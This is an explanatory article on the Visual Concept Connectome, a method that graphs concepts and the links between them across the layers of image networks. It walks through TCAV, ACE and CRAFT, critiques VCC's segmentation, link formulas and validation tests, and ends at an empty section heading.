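# The Visual Concept Connectome: mapping concepts and the links between them across the layers of vision models

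## Concepts inside an image model, and what TCAV and ACE measure

The Visual Concept Connectome (VCC) is a method that describes the inner workings of a trained image-recognition network as a graph. The nodes are visual concepts, such as "wheel" or "asphalt", that the method finds at successive layers. Weighted links show how much each concept contributes to concepts in later layers and to the network's final answer. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis introduced the method in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024) at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. All three worked at York University in Canada, with further posts at Samsung's AI centre in Toronto or the Vector Institute, an AI research institute.

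The first example of a Visual Concept Connectome is a graph for the class "tow truck" in VGG16, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The graph covers 13 layers. At the eighth layer, one concept consists of image regions that show wheels and another of regions that show asphalt. Both feed a ninth-layer concept labelled "wheel on the road". Concepts close to the input are much simpler. There, oriented patterns and the colour brown combine into green and brown oriented patterns. The last layer has only two concepts, the tow truck and a mixture of road, trees, people and the car on tow. Both strongly influence the class, so the network relies on the scene around a tow truck as well as on the truck.

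Researchers already knew that deep networks build complex patterns out of simpler ones, but they had no way to measure how much a particular concept at one layer contributes to a particular concept at another. Kowal and colleagues developed the Visual Concept Connectome to measure this. They wanted to know how many concepts a network holds, how strongly these are linked, and whether networks of different designs assemble them differently. The name comes from neuroscience, where a connectome is a full map of a brain's elements and their connections.

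### Layers, activations and concepts

An image network is a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. A layer with *m* units produces *m* activations for an image, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in an *m*-dimensional activation space. Images that the layer responds to similarly lie close together in this space. Finally, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

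VGG16 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its layers slide small filters across the output of the previous layer, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern is present at each location. Because the filters are small, a unit in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image, called its receptive field. The receptive field grows with depth. At four layers that Kowal and colleagues examined, it is 10, 32, 80 and 176 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. Vision transformers, the main alternative to CNNs, cut the image into patches and mix information between any two of them through an operation called attention, so their receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on.

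*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a 2014 study which found that, in a CNN, early layers detect edges and deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns.

Units in a network often respond to more than one concept, which makes it hard to interpret the network unit by unit. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of how a model that handles both images and text represents objects, describes a single neuron that responds to circles and squares and also to the colours pink and red. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more concepts than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced the effect in very small networks, for instance by training one to store five features in two dimensions. However, a neuron that responds to several concepts is only weak evidence of superposition.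 As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, a layer can hold its concepts along perfectly separate directions and still have mixed neurons if those directions do not line up with the units. In either case, single units are a poor guide to a layer's concepts. TCAV, ACE and VCC all represent a concept by a direction or a point in the activation space of a whole layer.

The word "concept" has no settled definition. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts and need not have a name in any human language. VCC uses a narrower, operational definition in which a concept is a group of image regions with similar activations at one layer, represented by the average of those activations.

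### TCAV: testing a concept that a person supplies

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. An analyst can use it to test, for example, whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The procedure has five steps.

1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and picks one layer of the network. Thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of the paper's tests.
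2. The network processes both sets. The analyst trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, which amounts to placing a flat boundary in activation space with the striped pictures on one side and the random ones on the other.
3. The vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the layer's activations. The gradient is a list with one entry per activation, giving the rate at which the logit would rise if that activation rose slightly. The analyst then takes the dot product of the gradient and the CAV: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.
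5. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which the dot product is positive.

In symbols, let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for image *x*, let *h* be the rest of the network from that layer up to the zebra logit, and let *v* be the CAV, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for that image, is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

and the score is the number of class images with *S*(*x*) > 0 divided by the number of class images. A positive *S*(*x*) means that a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit.

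For example, a layer might have only two units and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), the dot product is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the photograph counts as positive. For another with gradient (1, −2), the dot product is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so it does not count as positive. If 40 of 50 photographs count as positive, the TCAV score is 40/50 = 0.8.

A score of 0.8 means that stripes have a positive effect for 80% of the photographs, not that they account for 80% of the decision. The score ignores how large each effect is. For example, concept A might have a sensitivity of 0.01 for each of 40 photographs and −5 for each of the other 10, while concept B has 5 for each of the 40 and −0.01 for each of the 10. Both concepts score 0.8, but on average A lowers the logit by about 1 per unit step and B raises it by about 4. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation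 and note that a different measure could take magnitude into account. VCC uses the same sign-only count for its links, so the limitation also applies to its graphs.

In step 2, a classifier trained on any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, will still yield a vector, and that vector may by chance produce a high score. To guard against this, the analyst trains the CAV many times, typically 500, against a different batch of random pictures each time, and runs a two-sided t-test on the scores. The null hypothesis is a score of 0.5, the average expected from directions unrelated to the class. The analyst keeps only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, another CNN, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

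To check the scores against an approximate known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions then showed whether it had come to rely on the caption or the image. TCAV scores tracked this closely for cabs and cucumbers, the two classes the paper reports. Fifty people tried to identify the more important concept from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. They were right 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can separate two quite different cues, but it is less informative about concepts that overlap, such as wheels and cars. Barez and colleagues also class CAVs among methods that generally give correlational rather than causal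 evidence.

### ACE: finding concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. Someone studying a basketball classifier, for example, would probably test "ball" and "hoop" but might never think of "jersey". Kowal and colleagues call testing of this kind the closed-world setting, because a labelled dataset fixes the possible concepts in advance. In the open-world setting, a method has to discover the concepts from the network's activations.

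Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) proposed ACE, an open-world method, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE takes 50 images of one class and cuts each into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar colour. It cuts each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 patches, so that the segments include textures, object parts and whole objects. This produces about 7,250 segments per class. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the area around it with grey, and passes it through the network. Ghorbani and colleagues used Inception-V3, a CNN, and recorded the activations at a single late layer, which they chose as the best compromise between sensitivity to textures and sensitivity to objects.

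ACE then groups the segments with k-means clustering. The algorithm places *k* centres in activation space, assigns every segment to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The final averages are called centroids. Ghorbani and colleagues set *k* to 25 and kept the 40 segments nearest the centroid in each cluster. They discarded clusters whose segments came from only one or a few images, such as a cluster of grass segments from a single photograph of a police van. They kept any cluster with segments from more than half of the images, and kept less widespread clusters only if they had many segments. Each remaining cluster is a concept, and its segments replace the hand-collected pictures in TCAV, which scores the concept's importance to the class.

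For police vans, the tyres and the police logo scored as important and the asphalt did not, although asphalt is in nearly every picture and forms a good cluster. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. When 50 training images of the class were then checked, 48 contained jerseys, so the network had picked up a regularity in the dataset that few people would have thought to test.

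People found the clusters easy to recognise. When about 30 participants had to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with hand-labelled ones. When they were asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the same word or a synonym. Removing the five most important concepts from test images caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. However, ACE sometimes returns what looks to a person like the same concept several times, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea. The experiments did not establish whether the network represents these differently.

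### What a single layer leaves out

Both methods relate the concepts at one layer to the class. Suppose TCAV gave high scores to "wheel" and "asphalt" at layer 8 of the tow-truck network, and to "wheel on the road" at layer 9. These scores would be compatible with a network that builds the third concept from the first two, but also with one in which "wheel" influences the class by another route and "wheel on the road" depends mostly on "asphalt". Running ACE at every layer would give 13 lists of concepts with no links between them.

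Before VCC, CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) came closest to filling this gap. Fel, Picard and colleagues objected that ACE forces each segment into exactly one cluster and that its grey filling may distort the activations. CRAFT uses plain rectangular crops and replaces clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. It puts the crops' activations in a table **A**, with one row per crop, and approximates the table as a product, **A** ≈ **UW**ᵀ. The columns of **W** are concept directions, and each row of **U** gives the amount of each concept in one crop. No entry in **U** or **W** may be negative, so every crop is a sum of concepts and can contain several at once.

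CRAFT can also break a concept into sub-concepts from an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues argue that distinct concepts merge late in a network, as it pulls all images of a class together, and that the result can be hard to interpret. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the puzzling concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer to find the sub-concepts. When the researchers showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the sub-concept or its parent, about 75% chose the sub-concept, among machine-learning experts and lay people alike.

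CRAFT measures a concept's importance with the total Sobol index instead of TCAV's gradients, which Fel and colleagues consider noisy, and noisier the farther a layer is from the output. To compute the index, CRAFT multiplies the amounts in **U** by random factors between 0 and 1, which weakens or removes each concept, and calculates the share of the resulting variation in the output that involves each concept, alone or in combination with others. Unlike TCAV, the index takes the size of an effect into account. It also ranked concepts more faithfully in their tests, where removing its top-ranked concepts reduced the class score faster than removing TCAV's.

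But the index measures only influence on the network's output. Kowal and colleagues observe that CRAFT provides no way to quantify how much a sub-concept contributes to its parent. CRAFT finds sub-concepts by looking at what the earlier layer represents in crops where the parent is strong, so asphalt could qualify simply because it tends to appear next to wheels, even if the later layer doesn't use it. To measure this contribution, VCC keeps TCAV's procedure but replaces the class logit with the distance to a concept at a later layer.

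## How VCC finds concepts at each layer

VCC has to find the concepts at each layer before it can measure how much "wheel" at one layer contributes to "wheel on the road" at the next. It takes a set of images of one class (Kowal and colleagues used 50 per class), a trained network and a list of layers to study. The output is a directed acyclic graph, in which every link points from an earlier layer to a later one or to the class, so no path leads back to its start. Each node is a concept, stored as a centroid along with the image segments that belong to it.

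VCC can analyze every layer of a network or only a few. On one graphics card, a four-layer graph took about 15 minutes to compute on average and an all-layer graph about 36 hours. For the four-layer graphs, Kowal and colleagues chose layers spaced roughly evenly through each network and always included the last layer before the final classification step. They name the lack of a method for choosing layers as a limitation. They suggest building a large graph and then trimming its least important nodes and links, which would make the graph easier to read but would not save computing time.

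### Cutting the images into segments

Kowal and colleagues object that ACE divides images into patches by colour, without using the activations in which it then looks for concepts. For example, colour would separate a black tyre from its silver hub even if a layer responded to the whole wheel in the same way. ACE also uses the same patches for every layer, although early layers respond to small patterns and later ones to large objects.

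VCC segments each image by the network's own activations instead. In a convolutional layer, the activations of all channels at one location form a vector. The last block of ResNet50, a widely used CNN, produces a 7 × 7 grid of such vectors, with 2,048 entries each. VCC starts from the last selected layer and works back towards the input, one image at a time:

1. It clusters the vectors of the last selected layer, which divides the image into a few regions.
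2. It enlarges the outline of each region to fit the finer grid of the selected layer before it.
3. Within each region separately, it clusters that earlier layer's vectors, which splits the region into smaller ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches the earliest selected layer, and saves the regions from every layer as image segments.

VCC might first split a photograph of a tow truck into the truck and its surroundings. One layer earlier, it might split the truck into cab, crane and wheels, and the surroundings into road and trees.

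The clustering algorithm is maskSLIC, a variant of SLIC, which ACE uses to group pixels by colour and position. According to *Apply maskSLIC vs SLIC*, a documentation page for the image-processing library scikit-image, maskSLIC works within a chosen region and avoids SLIC's problems at irregular borders. VCC needs this because most of its regions have irregular outlines after the first split. VCC also runs maskSLIC on activations instead of colours.

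To decide how many pieces a region should have, VCC uses the silhouette method. For each point, let *a* be the average distance to the other points in its cluster and *b* the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A point with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8 scores 6/8 = 0.75, so it fits its own cluster much better than the nearest other cluster. VCC tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest average score, so one region may split into two pieces and its neighbour into five. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number another way could produce different segments and therefore a different graph. They don't consider this a serious problem because the silhouette method consistently gave them meaningful segments, but they report no comparison with an alternative.

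Because the regions are nested, a boundary from the last layer persists in all earlier ones. If it runs between a truck's wheels and the road, no segment of that image at an earlier layer can contain both. The segments at a layer also depend on which later layers the analyst selected, because each one adds a round of splitting. For example, the fourth layer of VGG16 gets its segments in the fourth round in the four-layer graph but in the tenth round in the 13-layer graph, so its concepts can differ between the two graphs.

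### The segment-size test

If segments reflect what a layer responds to, they should be larger in layers with larger receptive fields. To check this, Kowal and colleagues measured the average share of the image that a segment covers at four successive layers. The table gives their results for ResNet50 and for ViT-b, a vision transformer.

| Layer | ResNet50: receptive field (pixels) | VCC segments | ACE segments | ViT-b: receptive field (pixels) | VCC segments | ACE segments |
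|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 4.2% | 2.4% | 224 | 10.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 99 | 11.9% | 2.0% | 224 | 24.4% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 211 | 23.9% | 1.9% | 224 | 35.8% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 435 | 47.9% | 2.1% | 224 | 54.1% | 2.4% |

The growth of VCC's segments with depth is weak evidence that they match the layers. Every segment is a piece of a segment from the next selected layer, so segments would shrink towards the input even if the clustered activations were random numbers. Kowal and colleagues call the result "expected by design". ACE's average segment size also follows from its method, which is why it stays flat across layers. Ghorbani and colleagues cut each image in three rounds into a total of 145 patches, which together cover it three times. The average patch therefore covers 3/145 of the image, or about 2%, for any layer of any network.

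ViT-b's receptive field is the whole image at every layer, yet its segments grow from 10.0% to 54.1%. Kowal and colleagues plotted ViT-b's mean attention distance, a measure of how far across the image attention reaches on average, instead of its receptive field. That distance can vary between layers, but the nesting would have made the segments grow anyway. Segmenting each layer independently would be a better test of whether segment size follows the receptive field.

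### Grouping segments into concepts

VCC now has a pool of segments for each layer, drawn from all 50 images. For each segment, it sets every pixel outside the segment to zero, resizes the result to the network's input size, and passes it through the network up to the layer the segment came from. VCC already computed activations for these regions during segmentation, but those activations also reflect the surroundings. The activations over a wheel, for example, may partly depend on the asphalt next to it. Blanking the rest of the image removes this influence, but the network then processes mostly blank images, unlike the photographs it was trained on. The CRAFT paper raises the same objection to ACE's grey filling.

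VCC then averages each channel over all locations, so that a layer with 512 channels yields 512 numbers per segment, and groups the segments by k-means. In symbols, if **M**ⱼ is the set of blanked segments for layer *j* and *f*ⱼ computes that layer's activations, the concepts are the centroids

**Q**ⱼ = k-means(average over locations of *f*ⱼ(**M**ⱼ))

The number of clusters is 25 at every layer, as in ACE. Kowal and colleagues deliberately chose more clusters than they expected to need, so as to miss fewer concepts, and then removed the small ones. Since layers differ in how many segments they have, the minimum size varies. With the published constants, the formula for it is

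*Y* = −102 + 217 / (1 + e^(−0.0004*t*))

Kowal and colleagues don't define *t*, but their explanation implies that it is the number of segments at the layer. They describe *Y* as a number of images, but it must count segments, because it can reach 115 and there are only 50 photographs per class.

At *t* = 1,000 the exponential term is e^(−0.4) ≈ 0.67, so *Y* ≈ −102 + 217/1.67 ≈ 28. At *t* = 5,000 the minimum is about 89. The minimum rises more slowly than the number of segments, so the rule is more lenient for layers with many segments. With 5,000 segments, the average cluster has 200 members, more than twice the minimum. With 100 segments, the average cluster has four members, but the minimum is about nine.

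This matters most for the last layers. If ResNet50's final segments cover 47.9% of an image on average, 50 images yield only about 104 segments, so at most 11 of the 25 clusters can reach the minimum. The formula is probably one reason VCC finds few concepts in late layers.

Kowal and colleagues describe ACE's rule as a single minimum cluster size, but the rule also depended on how many photographs a cluster came from. VCC's formula uses only size, so a cluster of similar grass segments from two or three photographs could be kept as a concept of the class.

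Names such as "wheel on the road" are the researchers' own descriptions of the segments in a cluster. Kowal and colleagues did not repeat ACE's experiments with human participants, so it is unclear how often other people would recognise the same concepts.

### The suppression test

To check whether the concepts matter to the network, Kowal and colleagues removed them from its activations and measured the loss of accuracy. They did this for 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. At each of four layers, they picked one of the class's concepts at random and changed the activations **z** as follows:

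**z** → **z** − ε · **q** / ‖**q**‖

Here **q** is the concept's centroid, ‖**q**‖ is its length, and ε sets the strength of the suppression. Dividing by ‖**q**‖ scales the centroid to length 1, so a concept with large activations does not automatically cause more damage. For comparison, the researchers subtracted random directions.

In all the networks Kowal and colleagues tested, accuracy fell faster with the concepts than with random directions. For MobileNetv3, a small CNN, they report an area under the accuracy curve of 0.24 with concepts and 0.32 with random directions. Since they rescaled ε to run from 0 to 1, these areas are equivalent to average accuracies of 24% and 32% over the whole range. They rescaled ε separately for each network, so the results can't be used to compare how much concepts matter in different networks. They picked the concepts at random, which makes the result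 more convincing because it does not rest on a few concepts selected for their importance.

However, a random direction is an easy control to beat. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to any direction the network uses. With 512 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Subtracting a random direction therefore removes little of what the layer represents.

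Centroids also have an advantage unrelated to their meaning. The layers that Kowal and colleagues selected in VGG16 and ResNet50 set negative activations to zero, so a centroid in these layers has no negative entries. Subtracting it lowers many activations and raises none, whereas subtracting a random direction with both positive and negative entries lowers some and raises others. For this reason, even the average activation of randomly chosen segments might outperform a random direction.

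A centroid from another class would be a stricter control. If suppressing a tow-truck concept reduced accuracy on tow trucks more than suppressing a saxophone concept did, the difference could not come from a general drop in activations. This comparison would work best in late layers. Early concepts such as colours and textures are common to many classes, so a small difference there would not count against VCC. Kowal and colleagues did not report such a test. Their result shows that the centroids point in directions that affect the network's output, but not that each one represents a distinct concept.

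### k-means and sparse autoencoders

Like ACE, VCC assigns each segment to only one cluster. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions, avoid this by describing each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of those directions. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) call them the standard tool for this task, but use a form of k-means for their own graph of concepts across layers.

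They based the choice on a comparison in ResNet50. For each layer, they collected 50,000 activation vectors, each from one location in a different image, and favoured locations that contributed strongly to the output. They then extracted concepts with a sparse autoencoder and with bisecting k-means, which starts with one cluster and repeatedly splits clusters in two until it reaches the desired number. To compare the methods, they rebuilt the vectors from the concepts and divided the length of the error by the length of the original vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and replacing the vector with zeros scores 1.

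Bisecting k-means had lower error than the autoencoder in six of the eight layers reported. Its error in those six ranged from 0.37 to 0.69, compared with 1.25 to 1.90 for the autoencoder. It also used fewer concepts per vector. At the earliest layer compared, for example, it used an average of about 11 of 2,048 concepts, while the autoencoder used about 77.

The autoencoder's errors are suspiciously high, though. Any score above 1 is worse than outputting zeros, which suggests that these autoencoders were poorly trained or wrongly scaled. They did better than k-means in the last two layers, where their errors were about 0.5. The difference in how the two methods obtained their weights probably favoured k-means. The autoencoder estimated them with its own encoder, while Kim, Han and Kwak decompose vectors into k-means concepts with Lasso regression, which searches for the best sparse combination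 for each vector.

The k-means in this comparison also differs greatly from VCC's. Its dictionaries have eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels (16,384 in ResNet50's last block), and it can combine several to describe one vector. VCC has at most 25 concepts per layer for each class and assigns each segment to only one. VCC's reconstruction errors would probably be larger, but Kowal and colleagues don't report them.

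One advantage of k-means carries over to VCC. A centroid is an average of activations that the network produced, so an analyst can look up the nearest examples to see what it represents. When Kim, Han and Kwak did this for the class "grasshopper", the k-means concepts showed recognisable antennae, eyes and body parts, while the autoencoder's concepts were harder to label. They present this single class as an illustration and did not base their choice of method on it.

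## How VCC measures the links between concepts

A concept at a later layer has no logit, so VCC replaces the logit in TCAV with the distance between a segment's activations at the later layer and the later concept's centroid. Kowal and colleagues call the resulting score Interlayer Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (ITCAV).

For the link from "wheel" at layer 8 to "wheel on the road" at layer 9, the calculation runs as follows:

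1. VCC trains a CAV for "wheel" as in TCAV, using the layer-8 activations of the "wheel" segments and of random images.
2. It passes each "wheel on the road" segment through the network and measures the distance between the segment's layer-9 activations and the "wheel on the road" centroid.
3. It computes the gradient of this distance with respect to the layer-8 activations.
4. It takes the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. A negative result means that a small step towards "wheel" at layer 8 brings the segment closer to "wheel on the road" at layer 9.
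5. The weight of the link is the fraction of "wheel on the road" segments that the step brings closer.

Suppose the earlier layer has two activations, (*a*, *b*), which the network turns into (*a*, 2*b*) at the later layer. The later concept's centroid is (2, 2) and the earlier concept's CAV is (0.6, 0.8). A segment with earlier activations (1, 0.5) has later activations (1, 1), at a distance of about 1.414 from the centroid. The gradient of this distance with respect to the earlier activations is (−0.707, −1.414), and its dot product with the CAV is about −1.556. The negative sign means that a small step along the CAV moves the segment closer to the centroid. For example, a step of 0.1 changes the earlier activations to (1.06, 0.58) and the later ones to (1.06, 1.16), which reduces the distance to 1.261.

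A weight of 0.9 means that the step brings 90% of the segments closer, while 0.1 means that it moves 90% of them away. A concept with no consistent effect therefore has a weight of about 0.5, not 0. The published graphs show larger weights as darker lines, so a concept that consistently works against a later one can be misread as a weak contributor.

VCC uses a single distance partly because it reduces computation. The alternative is to compute how every later activation depends on every earlier one. In VGG16, the last two layers that Kowal and colleagues selected produce 401,408 and 100,352 activations, so a full table of these dependencies would have about 40 billion entries per segment. The gradient of one distance has 401,408 entries, and VCC can reuse it for every concept at the earlier layer, since only the CAV changes.

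VCC applies TCAV's significance test to each link, using 20 sets of random images from Broden, a dataset of labelled objects, textures and colours. The test removes unstable scores but not small effects, so a link that scores close to 0.55 every time will pass. For links from the last selected layer to the class, VCC uses the ordinary TCAV score.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Kowal and colleagues print the sensitivity without a minus sign. If **a** is a segment's activations at the earlier layer, *g* the part of the network between the two layers, **q** the later concept's centroid and **v** the earlier concept's CAV, their formula is

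*S* = ∇‖*g*(**a**) − **q**‖ · **v**

and the weight is the fraction of segments with *S* > 0. In the example above, *S* is −1.556, so the segment would not count even though the step brings it closer to the centroid. Their text says that the score should be positive in exactly this case, so the intended formula must be −∇‖*g*(**a**) − **q**‖ · **v**. The formula is the same in the version that Kowal and colleagues published at CVPR. If their code followed it literally, every weight between layers would be 1 minus the intended value, and the darkest lines would mark the concepts that push hardest in the wrong direction.

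The pseudocode in the supplement by Kowal and colleagues counts segments with a sensitivity above 1, but they almost certainly meant 0. With a threshold of 1, whether a segment counted would depend on the scale of the activations in the two layers. That threshold would also conflict with the significance test, because random directions score 0.5 on average only if their sensitivities are equally likely to fall above or below the threshold.

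### The centroid as a target

Even with the right sign, distance to a centroid is an odd measure of how strongly a concept is present. The centroid is the average of the same segments VCC uses to compute the weight. Some of these segments fall below the average and others above it, so a step that moves the first group closer to the centroid moves the second group farther away.

In the example, if the centroid (2, 2) is the average of two segments and one has later activations (1, 1), the other must have (3, 3). The two segments' sensitivities are then equal in size and opposite in sign. The link therefore gets a weight of 0.5, the value for no effect, although a step along the CAV raises both later activations in both segments. When the network between the two layers is linear, as here, the sensitivities multiplied by the distances add up to zero over the cluster for any CAV, so no link can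 reach a weight of 1.

Real networks are not linear, so weights can move away from 0.5, but it is unclear how much of that movement reflects the earlier concept's contribution. Kowal and colleagues report average weights for ResNet50 that fit this concern. The averages are 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48 for the links between layers, but 0.92 for the links to the class, which don't involve a centroid. This evidence is only suggestive, since a mixture of high and low weights would also average about 0.5.

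Kowal and colleagues see the distance as an advantage because it reduces noise by penalising the dimensions in which a segment differs from its concept. But the gradient gives the most weight to the dimensions in which a segment differs most from the centroid. If a segment differs for an incidental reason, the score will largely measure whether the earlier concept corrects that difference.

### What a CAV picks up

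The CAV, the other vector in the dot product, has its own weaknesses. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied three in *Explaining Explainability*: CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, entangled with other concepts, or tied to a position in the image.

They call two CAVs consistent if adding one at the earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other at the later layer. They proved that this requires the network between the layers to be linear, apart from a component whose value repeats each time the first CAV is added. Networks are unlikely to meet this condition in practice. For the concept "striped" in ResNet50, even vectors optimised for consistency were not consistent, although ordinary CAVs came closer than random vectors.

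TCAV can therefore give different answers at different layers. In ResNet50, stripes seemed to help the classes "tiger" and "leopard" at the penultimate layer tested, but not at earlier ones. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues scored each pair of concept and class from 0, if the concept helps at half the layers and hurts at the other half, to 1, if it has the same effect at every layer. The average was 0.87 for 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet50, and 0.84 on Elements, their synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. However, 14% of the ResNet50 scores and 23% of the Elements scores were 0.5 or lower.

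This is a smaller problem for VCC than for TCAV. VCC finds concepts and trains CAVs separately at each layer, so it doesn't require "wheel" to be the same thing at layers 8 and 9. A link is supposed to measure how the representation changes from one layer to the next.

Entanglement is a more serious problem. In one version of Elements, only triangles could be red. "Red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour was not part of the definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not rely on red. Instead, the CAV for red pointed partly towards triangles. When red and triangle always occurred together, their CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as different CAVs for a single concept are.

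Wheels and asphalt also often occur together. If their CAVs overlap at layer 8, both can receive a high weight for "wheel on the road" even if layer 9 uses only one of them. VCC's links were meant to resolve this ambiguity, which CRAFT's sub-concepts left open. Blanking the rest of the image keeps asphalt pixels out of the wheel segments, but it can't separate directions that the network learned to associate.

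VCC's training procedure may also add overlap between CAVs. The positive examples for each CAV are segments on a black background, while Kowal and colleagues describe the negative examples as random images. A classifier can partly tell these apart by the black area, which would give every CAV at a layer a shared component unrelated to its concept. In a network for diagnosing skin cancer, Nicolson and colleagues found that classifiers for medical concepts were 50–65% accurate with random images as negatives, and 60–75% accurate with images labelled as lacking the concept. For VCC, segments from the other concepts at the same layer would be better negatives, since they also have black backgrounds.

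Position could have a similar effect. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes on only one side of the image, the CAV had values near zero for the other side, so that side had little effect on the score. Asphalt is usually at the bottom of a photograph, so a CAV for asphalt may partly represent "at the bottom". Nicolson and colleagues recommend plotting the size of a CAV's entries at each location, which would reveal this in a CNN. To detect entanglement, they compare the CAVs of different concepts with one another. Kowal and colleagues don't report doing either check.

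### The path-strength test

Kowal and colleagues tested the weights indirectly. For each concept, they averaged the weights along every path through the graph from the concept to the class, then averaged the results over all the paths. This average path strength summarises the concept's connection to the class. They compared it with the logit sum, calculated by passing all of the concept's segments through the network and adding up the logits for the class.

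For example, a concept at the third of four layers might have links of 0.6 and 0.4 to two concepts at the fourth, which have links of 0.9 and 0.8, respectively, to the class. The links average 0.75 on the first path and 0.6 on the second, so the average path strength is 0.675. If the concept has three segments with logits of 5, 3 and 4, its logit sum is 12.

The two measures were positively correlated in VGG16, ViT-b and four other models, though Kowal and colleagues give no correlation coefficient in the text. They conclude that the combined weights predict whether a concept is representative of the class.

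That is much weaker than showing that individual links are right. Swapping the 0.6 and 0.4 in the example would change which later concept the earlier one mainly feeds, but the average path strength would still be 0.675. Averaging also hides weak links in a path, since weights of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same average as two weights of 0.5.

The link to the class is a further problem because it is a TCAV score, which already measures an effect on the logit. This link makes up a quarter of each path from the first of four layers, half of each path from the third, and the whole path from the fourth. With ResNet50's average weights, a typical path strength would rise from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.65, 0.70 and 0.92 at the later ones. This rise would occur even if every weight between layers had the wrong sign. Later segments are also larger, and a larger piece of a tow truck will probably produce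 a higher tow-truck logit. If the comparison pooled concepts from several layers, depth alone could have produced some of the correlation.

The logit sum also depends on how many segments a concept has. A concept with 200 segments and an average logit of 2 scores 400, while one with 40 segments and an average logit of 8 scores 320. This dependence could strengthen or weaken the correlation. A fairer test would use the average logit, compare concepts within one layer, and check whether the real weights give a stronger correlation than shuffled ones.

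### Testing a link by removing a concept

A direct test of a link would remove the earlier concept and see how the later one changes. Kim, Han and Kwak did this in 2026 for their own graph of concepts across layers, the Interlayer Concept Graph. Its nodes are concepts found with k-means, which they chose over sparse autoencoders. The graph can trace an individual image, whereas a VCC graph summarises a class.

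To calculate a link, VCC rebuilds the earlier layer's activations as a weighted sum of concepts and passes the result through the part of the network between the two layers. At each location, it measures the cosine similarity between the output and the later concept, then adds up the similarities, with more weight on locations where the later concept is strong. An attribution method divides this total among the earlier concepts. Each link reflects the size of an effect as well as its sign. This approach also avoids two weaknesses of ITCAV, which needs random images and relies on closeness to an average instead of similarity in direction.

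Kim, Han and Kwak tested several attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images, using six layers of ResNet50. For each method, they removed the earlier concepts one at a time, starting with the one the method ranked most important, and tracked the highest similarity to the later concept at any location. They also ran the test in reverse, adding concepts to an empty layer. With a good ranking, the similarity should fall quickly as concepts are removed and rise quickly as they are added.

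Integrated Gradients did better in both tests than Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT, LRP and SHAP. It scales the activations up from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the amount of each concept present. With this method, the similarity sometimes rose above its normal level as concepts were restored, then fell when the negatively ranked ones returned. Some concepts in earlier layers therefore suppress concepts in later ones, so it is a drawback that VCC's graphs show these effects as faint lines.

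Kim, Han and Kwak did not include ITCAV in their comparison and mention VCC only as earlier work, so their results don't show how well VCC's links would do. Their test is also limited because it removes concepts from rebuilt activations, which differ noticeably from the originals, and they do not claim to have formally identified causes.

A similar test would be easy to add to VCC. Kowal and colleagues already suppress concepts by subtracting their centroids, but measure only the loss of accuracy. They could instead subtract "wheel" at layer 8 and measure how much less the layer-9 activations resemble "wheel on the road". If the weights are right, suppressing a concept with a weight of 0.9 should reduce the resemblance more consistently than suppressing one with a weight of 0.5.

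## What the graphs showed about networks and their errors

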